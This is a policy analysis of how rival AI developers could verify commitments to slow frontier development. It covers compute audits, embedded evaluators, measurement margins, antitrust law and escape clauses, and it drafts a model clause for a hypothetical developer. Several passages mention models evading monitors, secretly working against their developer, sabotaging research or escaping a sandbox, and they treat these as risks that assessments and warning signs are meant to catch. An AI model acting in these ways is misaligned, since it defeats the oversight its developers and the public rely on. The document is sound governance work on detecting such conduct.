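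## Checking compliance when developers do not trust one another

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that a real slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes its warning that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

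An inspector has to confirm both that a developer has described its declared work accurately and that it isn't doing other work in secret. Halden's logs can show how it trained a declared model, but an inspector would have to use chip sales, cloud contracts and electricity use to find out whether Halden has other chips. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, monitoring compute is the most straightforward place to start, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could compel their owners to hand over logs.

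### What a rival would need to see

| Promise | What a rival needs to know | Who could show it | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiple | The operation counts for the new model and the baseline, and that neither count leaves anything out | An auditor with access to the logs, or the cloud company that owns the chips | The size of the next model |
| Waiting period or review interval | When training ended, when use began and when the last assessment finished | Anyone, if the developer publishes a report; otherwise an auditor | When the next model is due |
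| Safety board's decision | The evidence the board saw, and whether anyone left out bad results | An assessor who can run tests and question staff | Training methods and weaknesses in the safeguards |

According to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could verify, now or soon, the amount of compute and how a developer divides it between training and running models. They could use human audits, software records that are difficult to falsify, or mechanisms in the hardware.

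Developers have a reason to keep their operation counts private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. If a rival learned that Halden had used 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and guessed that the model had been trained on 40 trillion tokens, it could use the standard formula to calculate that the model had about 400 billion active parameters. Even if an auditor published only that the count was above the limit, rivals would learn that a large model was coming.

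Dates reveal less, and anyone can see whether a promised report has come out. A promise not to use a model internally for 60 days is harder to check, because the auditor has to establish that nobody used it. If Halden files a fingerprint of each version, the auditor can search the logs for research jobs that used a version too early. The search will miss any jobs that engineers ran on a machine the logs don't cover.

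To check a safety board's judgement, a rival would need the test results, the training records and probably the model itself, which Halden would never give a competitor. The evidence may also describe how a model got past its monitors, and publishing that could help others evade monitoring. Halden's rivals therefore have to rely on an assessor they trust more than they trust Halden.

Arms control negotiators faced the same choice between assurance and secrecy. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical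 expert. Each government was deciding how much doubt to accept, and AI developers would have to do the same before they could say how much access an auditor needs.

### Larsen and Dean's audited compute disclosures

Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Companies would then move compute away from research that makes models more capable. The AI Futures Project published the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, on its blog in November 2026.

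The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry records who ran the job and when, what type of chip it used and how many chip-hours it took. Entries for research jobs also identify the code and data. When a model answers requests, the entry records which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output is later used for training.

Next, the company converts the hours into a common unit, since a new chip does more computation per hour than an old one. AI classifiers and human staff then separate capabilities work from everything else. Larsen and Dean define capabilities work broadly, to include research that helps with safety but also makes models more capable. They admit there are many edge cases, but their definition settles the most common argument in advance, because a company can't exempt a project just by showing that it has some safety benefit.

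The company then publishes how it divides its compute. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company that isn't holding back uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training material. After moderate pacing, the same company uses 20% for capabilities and 51% for serving customers.

Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), a longer version on a separate website, suggests a disclosure every two weeks. Each disclosure would explain the method, estimate the error and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

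If 10% of the compute that Halden lists as other research really goes to capabilities, a disclosure of 30 sampled projects has a 96% chance of including at least one that is mislabelled. If the share is only 2%, the chance is 45% for one disclosure and 91% over four. This only helps if readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which a company would have a strong incentive to make unremarkable.

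Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a capped company would be under great pressure to evade the cap. They worry most about work on computers outside the company and capabilities research under another label, both of which can happen without anyone intending to lie. They want the disclosure to go into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later into financial reports, where a false statement would carry real liability. They think this alone would prompt a lot of internal checking, since a chief executive and board would want to be sure the disclosure was accurate.

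Dean and Larsen estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditor. In their summary of the auditing plan, they don't state what this is a percentage of, and the difference is large under a tight cap. If it means 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports using 15% of its compute on capabilities is using between about 14% and 16%. If it means six percentage points of the company's total compute, the true share could be anywhere from 9% to 21%. An agreement that uses the 6% figure has to specify which it means.

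Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use that term for the rapid acceleration they expect once AI systems do most AI research. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments should use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

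One weakness of the cap is that it limits the share of compute a company uses for capabilities work, not the amount. A company that cuts this share from 66% to 15% has 23% as much compute for that work as before. If it then buys enough chips to quadruple its total compute, it has 91% as much as it started with. A cap on chip-hours would avoid this, although the two sides would have to renegotiate it as chips and methods improved.

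The logs would be useful even to a drafter who doesn't want a cap. They record which model launched which research job and when, so an auditor could use them to check whether a developer observed a waiting period. They also contain most of what an auditor needs to count the operations in a training run. As Larsen and Dean argue, almost any promise to slow down is open to the suspicion that the company is ignoring it on compute that nobody else knows about.

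### What embedded evaluators have been able to see

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators and negotiate the terms with them, while a bank does not pick its supervisor.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings. METR may criticise the redactions in public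 as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier in which evaluators would see more and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

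METR has enough access that it was able to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But it isn't allowed to see model architecture, which would probably make it harder to verify a fourfold compute trigger, because the usual formula for compute depends on the number of active parameters. METR would have to work from chip-hours instead.

Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside groups.

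| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
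| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

These groups get access to material including unreleased models, source code and training data. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which staff the team may speak to. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

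The rules about talking to employees are the most serious limitation for anyone checking a promise. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with her. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Suppose an engineer knows that her team used a new model on day 10 of a 60-day wait. She could tell an assessor in a minute what might take a week to find in the logs, but under these rules OpenAI would know that she was talking.

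Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers will at least know that something is missing.

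OpenAI defends the programme by saying that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, accepts that the assessors are credible and that OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, because assessors must ask to speak to anyone not on the list and lose their access after six weeks, while OpenAI's employees face neither restriction.

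The short terms would also make it hard to check a continuing promise. An assessor who leaves after four months cannot confirm that a developer kept to a 180-day review interval, or that it did not shorten a waiting period the month after the assessor left. Neither company has announced that its evaluators will certify compliance with a particular compute limit or waiting period, so a drafter who wants that certification has to write it into the evaluator's contract.

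Evaluators also need enough people. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one researcher later wrote that the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Before Apollo Research's own pilot began, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if nobody acts on their findings.

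One existing arrangement comes close to what rival developers need to check one another's compliance. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer and a public report, and the developers approved which confidential facts it could publish. An evaluator who works inside several companies could tell each of them whether the others had kept a promise, without passing on any secrets. METR now has staff or agreements at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but OpenAI has so far confined its alignment assessment to a single training run.

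### Measurement error near a hard limit

Even an honest auditor will make errors when measuring compute, and these can lead to false accusations. Many such accusations would end an agreement between rivals. Suppose Halden trains a new model with 3.5 times the compute of its baseline, under a fourfold limit, and the auditor's measurement may be up to 25% too high or too low. The reading will then fall between 2.6 and 4.4. If every error in that range is equally likely, the auditor has a 21% chance of reporting a multiple above 4, although Halden has kept its promise.

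The parties can prevent this by agreeing on a margin. If measurements can be off by up to 25%, a true multiple of 4 is never measured as more than 5, so the parties could treat only a measurement above 5 as proof of a breach.

| True multiple | Range of readings | Chance of a reading above 4 | Chance of a reading above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.4 to 4.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.4 | 21% | 0% |
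| 4.0 | 3.0 to 5.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 5.0 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 90% | 50% |
| 6.7 | 5.0 to 8.4 | 100% | 100% |

The margin protects honest developers but also lets some breaches through. A company that uses five times the baseline's compute has an even chance of escaping detection, and is certain to be caught only at about 6.7 times. If missing a breach would be very dangerous, the parties could keep the line at 4 and expect each developer to stay below 3.2. Measurement error then counts against the developer, which is fair if the error comes mostly from its own poor logs.

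The multiple is a ratio of two counts, and the baseline's count may be wrong too. If each count can be off by 25% independently, a true multiple of 3.5 could be measured as anything from 2.1 to 5.8. The auditor can avoid much of this error by using the same method for both models, because an error that inflates both counts by the same proportion cancels out.

Halden and its rivals might write the margin like this:

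> The auditor will publish only whether the multiple is at most 4, above 4 but no more than 5, or above 5. If the reading is in the middle range and Halden has not fully assessed the model, Halden will stop using it while the auditor repeats the count, for up to 14 days. If the reading is above 5 and Halden used the model without a full assessment, Halden has broken the agreement.

Repeating a count reduces random errors but doesn't correct a method that always errs in the same direction. The United States and the Soviet Union had this problem with the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapons tests above 150 kilotons. Each country estimated the other's yields from seismic waves, and American officials put the uncertainty at about a factor of two. A test exactly at the limit could therefore look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons.

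In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. Many seismologists disagreed, arguing that the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock under the Nevada site, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. Adding seismic stations far from the site could not settle the question, because they would all have recorded waves that started in the same rock.

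In a joint experiment in 1988, each of the two countries measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, with instruments close to the blast. They then negotiated new verification rules that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990, more than 16 years after they had signed it. They had agreed early on that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them.

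AI developers could copy both ideas. Two rivals could each train the same small model on their own chips, using a number of operations agreed in advance, and let the auditor measure both runs. If the auditor's figure for one company came out 20% too high, everyone would know how to correct it before anyone made an accusation. The treaty's timetable is less encouraging, because a compute trigger would be long out of date after 16 years.

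### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as an output restriction under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. An output restriction is an agreement between competitors to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. If restricting output is the agreement's only purpose, it is illegal "per se", and the court will not consider whether it had any benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

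A shared 15% cap on capabilities research, or a rule that no company may release a new model within 60 days of its last one, would make customers wait longer for better products. Holland & Knight doubt that any safety justification would save an agreement that a court saw as a bare restriction on competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument from an engineers' society, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

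The firm suggests that a court would take a very different view of an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. But such an agreement would give companies little assurance that their rivals will wait.

Parallel promises carry less antitrust risk than an agreement. If a competitor independently copies Halden's 60-day wait, the similarity alone does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. A court can still infer an agreement from the circumstances, for example if the two chief executives discussed the number beforehand. A public offer to wait if others do is riskier than an unconditional promise, because the Federal Trade Commission has treated invitations to collude as unlawful in themselves. The law therefore discourages the conditional promises that would protect a company from falling behind its competitors.

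Support from officials gives companies only limited protection under antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials knew of and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this would not have given them immunity, because Congress had set a specific procedure for obtaining it. AI companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, but a favourable reply does not stop a state or a customer from suing.

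Legislation is the most reliable solution to the antitrust problem. Holland & Knight find only partial protection in existing laws, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which makes some joint research easier to defend in court. Congress could exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law, as Amodei suggested when he mentioned waivers. Alternatively, it could impose the compute limit or waiting period itself, which would avoid the problem altogether because companies that follow a legal requirement have not agreed with one another to restrain trade. Congress could then also require audits that companies would not accept voluntarily.

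### Coordinated pausing after a failed test

Rivals could also agree to pause work when one of them finds a dangerous model, however much compute was used to train it. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such a scheme, in which developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing and deploying similar models. The other developers are told of the failure and pause their work on similar models. They all restrict access to similar models that customers already use, and stop publishing related research. The developer of the failed model investigates the failure and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

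Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme in which developers pause when tests find a dangerous model. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of its tests found such a model. Or a law could require the tests and the pauses.

Unlike a compute cap, this scheme lets a large model go ahead if it is harmless and stops every developer if a small model is dangerous. But rivals would have much more to verify. They would need to know that each developer had run the tests properly, reported every failure and stopped the right work. Alaga and Schuett leave open what counts as failing and which models are "similar", and call the danger threshold one of the hardest parts of the scheme to define.

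A company has less reason to hide a bad result under a shared pause than if it had to pause alone, because its competitors stop too. But a shared pause may tempt a company that has fallen behind to fail a test on purpose, since that would also halt the leader, and the leader may suspect it of doing so. Having a common auditor run the tests would remove much of that suspicion.

False alarms would be disruptive because each one stops the whole group. If five developers each test three models a year, and a harmless model has a 2% chance of failing, there is a 26% chance each year that all five will pause unnecessarily. Raising the threshold would make false alarms less likely, but dangerous models would pass more often. By contrast, a false reading on Halden's compute would at first affect only Halden.

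A common auditor could also notify the other developers of a failure, so they wouldn't have to contact one another. Alaga and Schuett think this might avoid some antitrust concerns. Rivals would exchange less sensitive information, but they would still have agreed in advance to pause work at the same time, which a court could treat as an output restriction. Only the version of their proposal in which the law requires the pause clearly avoids this problem.

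## Combining fixed triggers with judgement in one clause

Rivals can check a compute or time trigger fairly easily but can't easily check reviewers' judgement, which can catch a dangerous model that the trigger misses. A drafter can combine the trigger and the judgement in one clause, provided the text makes clear which prevails when they conflict.

### Four ways to combine them

The loosest combination uses a number to start a review and leaves the outcome to the reviewers. Anthropic's old fourfold trigger worked roughly like this. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as signs of a dangerous capability. The company's Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies, before it decides whether the model has reached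 a dangerous level of capability. The scores make a problem harder to overlook, but the strictness of the result depends on the group.

A fixed minimum with one-way discretion is stricter, because the reviewers can lengthen a wait but not shorten it. The delegation model supported this form, and Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe similarly found that a simple cap on inflation was the best rule for central banks. Amodei wants the same relationship between levels of government, and writes that a federal AI law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling". thezvi quotes the passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. American states could then require a longer wait than Congress did, but not a shorter one.

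An outside body can also update the number. Under Amodei's proposed law, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds and could extend the waiting period. No company could pass a threshold without matching improvements in safety, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on compute, but he suggests no values for them.

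If an outside body controls the number, a company cannot change it when it becomes inconvenient, but the rule then depends on how that body behaves. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. He also expects large companies to end up writing the rules. A legislature can reduce both dangers by limiting the agency to a range, such as a wait of 60 to 180 days, so that the agency cannot abolish the wait if it is captured or make the wait permanent if it is overzealous.

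The remaining combination is a rule with an escape clause that states when a company may set its promise aside, who decides, and what consequences follow.

### What an escape clause should cost

Suppose attackers are using an unknown software flaw to shut down hospitals, and Halden has a new model that could find the flaw. The model is on day 10 of a 60-day wait. Halden should probably use it, but nobody can list every such emergency in advance. If the commitment instead allows exceptions "in exceptional circumstances", Halden's managers will treat many situations as exceptional.

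Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied the same problem in central banking. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would also harm the government. In ordinary times that harm outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker can resist pressure. In an extreme shock the benefit would outweigh the harm, so the banker gives way.

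Halden's board could appoint a strict safety officer on similar terms. Overruling the officer has to carry a penalty large enough that the board won't do it whenever a wait is annoying, but small enough that the model doesn't stay idle while the hospitals are down.

To estimate the right cost of invoking the clause, let *g* be Halden's own gain from skipping the wait, *e* the harm that skipping would prevent, and *r* the expected harm from using an untested model. If Halden cares fully about *e* but ignores *r*, it will skip the wait whenever *g* + *e* is greater than the cost. Skipping benefits society only when *e* is greater than *r*. The two conditions match if the cost is *g* + *r*.

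If the new model would earn Halden $5 million a day, Halden gains $300 million by skipping the 60-day wait. With *r* at $100 million, the right charge for skipping is $400 million. Halden then waits in ordinary times, when *e* is zero, and skips the wait in an emergency that would do $700 million of damage. But if a rival starts taking its customers and each day becomes worth $10 million, Halden gains $600 million by skipping, and a fixed charge of $400 million no longer deters it.

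A penalty measured in time scales with the value of a day, whatever that value is. Suppose Halden must add two days to its next model's wait for each day it skips now. If it gives the next model's days 80% of the weight of this one's, the penalty is 1.6*g*, and Halden skips only when *e* is more than 0.6*g*. The penalty fails if Halden gives the next model's days half the weight or less, which a company might do if it expected the race to be over by then. The clause should also forbid a second exception until Halden has served the extra days, because otherwise Halden could postpone them indefinitely.

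Under OpenAI's framework, the company's leaders face few consequences for overruling its strict Safety Advisory Group. They appoint the group's members for one-year terms and make the final decisions. They can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board may reverse a decision, but the framework sets no penalty for going against the group's advice.

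### Promises that depend on competitors

The escape clauses that developers have written mostly concern competitors. OpenAI's applies when another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements for that type of capability, provided it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledges the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share evidence that they are.

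The public acknowledgement gives OpenAI some reason not to invoke the clause. But the framework also takes competitors into account in ordinary decisions. When the advisory group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including what the public knows about their safeguards. A careless competitor can therefore affect such a decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause or meets its conditions.

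If other developers had the same clause, one release could lead several of them to loosen their promises in turn. Suppose four companies each block 95% of attempts to misuse their models, and a fifth releases an equally capable model that blocks 20%. The first of the four lowers its block rate to 30%. It can argue honestly that this adds little danger, because attackers would use the fifth company's model anyway. The second company can now cite both the first and the fifth, and the remaining two can follow in the same way. No company may go below 20%, because each has to stay above the one it cites.

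If the fifth company withdraws its model, the danger should fall. But the other four are still at about 30%, and each can cite the others to justify staying there. OpenAI's clause doesn't state when the company must restore its old safeguards. A drafter could make any reduction expire after 30 days unless an outside evaluator confirms that the carelessly released model that prompted it is still available. The drafter could also exclude as evidence any safeguards that a rival had lowered under a similar clause.

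Anthropic's earlier clause was easier to invoke in one respect, because a careless competitor only had to be "on track to imminently pass" a danger threshold. Two companies could each have cited a forecast about the other before either had released anything. Williams and Freund note that the clause also obliged Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

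Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Since February 2026 it has started from weaker ones and promised to strengthen them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. A rival's release can stop the stronger promises from taking effect, but it can't loosen them much because they are not yet in force.

Anthropic's promise to delay its work while it is clearly ahead lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it ends when a rival catches up, even a careless one. Its promise to match careful competitors depends on all of them meeting the standard. If each of five competitors has an independent 80% chance of meeting it, all five will do so only 33% of the time, even if Anthropic has perfect information. Two companies with this clause could also wait for each other forever.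 An evaluator with access to both could solve that by confirming on the same day that each is ready.

Another clause in Anthropic's appendix applies when just one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost. Anthropic says it will then make a "significant effort to meet or exceed" that standard, but it doesn't promise to delay a model while it does so. The clause can spread cheap improvements but is little help with expensive ones.

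Competitor clauses are easiest to defend when the risk is misuse by customers. If anyone can already use a rival's model to write a cyberattack, strict filters on Halden's model prevent fewer attacks. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make it safer for Halden to let an untested model help build its successor. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between these cases, since it covers every capability its framework tracks, including AI self-improvement. A drafter should limit such a clause to public release.

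Rivals also release models often. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If any rival release could suspend Halden's 60-day wait, Halden would rarely complete it.

### The bank law that forced regulators to act

American bank supervision is the longest test of replacing discretion with fixed numbers. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators could choose whether and how to act against a weak bank, and they preferred to work informally with its managers. *Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 72 cases of banks that had difficulty meeting minimum capital standards. In about half, the regulators' work neither improved the bank's capital nor fixed what had depleted it. GAO judged that regulators could and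 should have taken stronger action in 37 of the cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators took such action.

Capital is roughly what a bank would have left after paying everything it owed, so it measures how much the bank can lose before its depositors or their insurer lose money. In 1991 Congress passed a law that divided banks into five categories by capital and required "prompt corrective action" as a bank fell into lower categories. The main thresholds during the 2008 crisis included levels of the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's core capital with its total assets.

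| Category | Total capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What the law required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Nothing under these rules |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | A plan to rebuild capital, and limits on growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Usually a sale of shares or a merger |
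| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Usually closure within 90 days |

The 90-day deadline allows an exception. A regulator can do something other than close the bank or put it under government control if it documents why the alternative would work better and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, agrees. The exception lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes the case again. The drafter of an AI release commitment could copy all three conditions.

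For years few banks were in trouble, so nobody could tell how well the law worked. No bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. Then more than 300 failed in about four years, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that failed after going through the process caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through it.

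The 157 banks that failed in 2010 had assets of about $93 billion and cost the fund an estimated $24 billion, or 26 cents for each dollar of assets. A law that closes banks while they still have 2% of their assets in equity should in theory cost the fund nothing, so the banks' recorded capital must have greatly overstated their real capital. According to GAO, bad loans, falling earnings and poor management usually come before a fall in capital, and by the time capital has fallen a bank may be beyond rescue. In GAO's statistical tests, measures of loan quality and liquidity (how easily a bank can raise cash) were important predictors of failure.

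Regulators' record does not support relying on judgement instead of capital triggers. They had discretion to act before the triggers were reached, and they often knew which banks were in trouble. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. Yet in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the process began or the bank failed. The review by the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the capital rules appropriately, but that relying on capital had limited what the rules could achieve.

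The law may still have helped, even though losses were similar. Regulators told GAO that it encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. A bank that survived because it raised money to stay above a threshold wouldn't appear among the failures.

A binding trigger fails when its indicator lags the danger, but permission to act earlier is a poor remedy, because bank regulators had that freedom and failed to use it. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers that would require early and forceful action. An AI commitment needs the same addition, because planned compute gives an early warning but doesn't account for better methods, and measured effective compute comes later. The clause should allow reviewers to step in early and also list warning signs that oblige them to make a decision.

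### A model clause

Halden's clause could read as follows:

> (1) Halden will fully assess a new model if its effective compute, forecast before training or measured afterwards, is at least four times that of the last fully assessed model, or if six months have passed since Halden completed its last full assessment. If it has no new model by then, it will assess the models in use, which may stay in use meanwhile. (2) Halden will use the new model only for testing until it has completed the assessment and 60 days have passed since it filed the finished model with its outside auditor. (3) Any of three reviewers, one of them from outside Halden, may order an assessment and a 60-day wait for any model at any time, or lengthen a wait. Reviewers may not cancel an assessment or shorten a wait. (4) If a model shows a warning sign listed in the annex, the reviewers will decide within seven days whether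 to use this power, and will publish their reasons within 30 days. Halden will use the model only for testing until they decide. (5) If the auditor confirms an emergency that a waiting model could help end, Halden may use the model for that purpose for up to 14 days. A competitor's release does not count as an emergency. Halden will announce the use within two days, and will add two days to the next model's wait for each day of use. It may not use this exception again until it has served the added days.

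Both the forecast and the measurement count under paragraph 1, so that Halden cannot pick the lower one. The auditor would apply the measurement margins the parties had agreed on. The annex might list warning signs such as a 20-point rise on any test of a dangerous ability, or an escape from a sandbox. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet from inside its research systems. Success in a drill like that would also be a good warning sign.

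### Three cases

Suppose Halden's engineers expect a planned run to produce a model with five times the effective compute of the last one, but tests show that the model has only 1.5 times as much. Halden must still carry out a full assessment and wait 60 days, because the forecast was above four times.

This false alarm costs less than it seems, because Halden generally loses less by holding back a weaker model. A model that is barely better than the old one might bring in only an extra $1 million a day, so a 60-day delay would cost $60 million, or $30 million if testing would have taken a month anyway. Halden's researchers also lose little by using the old model in the meantime. Halden then uses the measured figure as its next baseline, so a large, poor model doesn't raise the next trigger much.

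A few assessments that find no danger wouldn't show that the fourfold trigger is too strict. Even if one in five of the models that set it off were dangerous, there would be a 33% chance that the first five were all harmless. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 14 harmless models in a row, or about six years if one model set off the trigger every five months. A series of runs forecast at 3.8 or 3.9 times but later measured above four would be a more useful sign of failure, because it would suggest that engineers were adjusting their forecasts to avoid the wait.

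In the second case, three months after the last assessment, Halden finishes a model with only 1.2 times the effective compute, so neither the fourfold limit nor the six-month limit applies. But the model completes 60% of a set of network break-in tasks, up from 5% for the last model. Effective compute is an average over many abilities, so a large jump in one of them can leave it almost unchanged.

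The model is caught only if the annex includes a test of the ability to break into networks, or a reviewer notices the problem without one. If the annex includes the test, the 55-point rise stops all use except testing, and the reviewers have a week to decide. If any of them orders a full wait, Halden could lose $300 million, at $5 million a day. The annex will also cause false alarms. If each of 20 tests has a 1% chance a month of a false result, Halden would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm each month, or about two affected months a year. Each false alarm would stop use of a model for up to a week.

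If there is no such test and nobody notices, the six-month limit requires Halden to complete another full assessment in three months. That may be too late, as the model could help build its successor in the meantime. The clause will have failed if somebody discovers the ability after Halden has started using the model. Halden's published reasons would help explain whether it failed because the reviewers saw the result and approved the model, in which case Halden needs better reviewers, or because the annex had no relevant test and needs improving.

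For the third case, suppose Halden's new model is on day 20 of its wait when a competitor releases an equally capable one with weak safeguards. Halden must wait the remaining 40 days. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, Halden could already be using the model for research. At $5 million a day, the 40 days cost $200 million, and more if customers who leave don't come back. The wait also now prevents less misuse, because attackers can use the competitor's model. But Halden's testers still need the time to find out whether the new model would sabotage Halden's research.

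A drafter who finds that cost too high could let Halden end the public part of the wait on day 30 if the auditor confirms that the competitor's model is at least as useful to attackers. The restriction on research would stay at 60 days. This would weaken paragraph 3 in one defined situation, giving up some public protection to keep Halden in business.

The clause would be failing if careless competitors gained so much from each wait that careful companies no longer had much influence on how people build AI. Halden could detect this by comparing its position before and after several waits. Repeated "emergencies" shortly after competitors' releases would be another bad sign. If waiting proves too damaging, Halden should change the rule for later models but finish the wait it has already started.

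### Who may change the numbers

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but neither the framework nor Anthropic's policy requires advance notice of a change. At both companies, people whom the commitments are meant to restrain can change them quickly.

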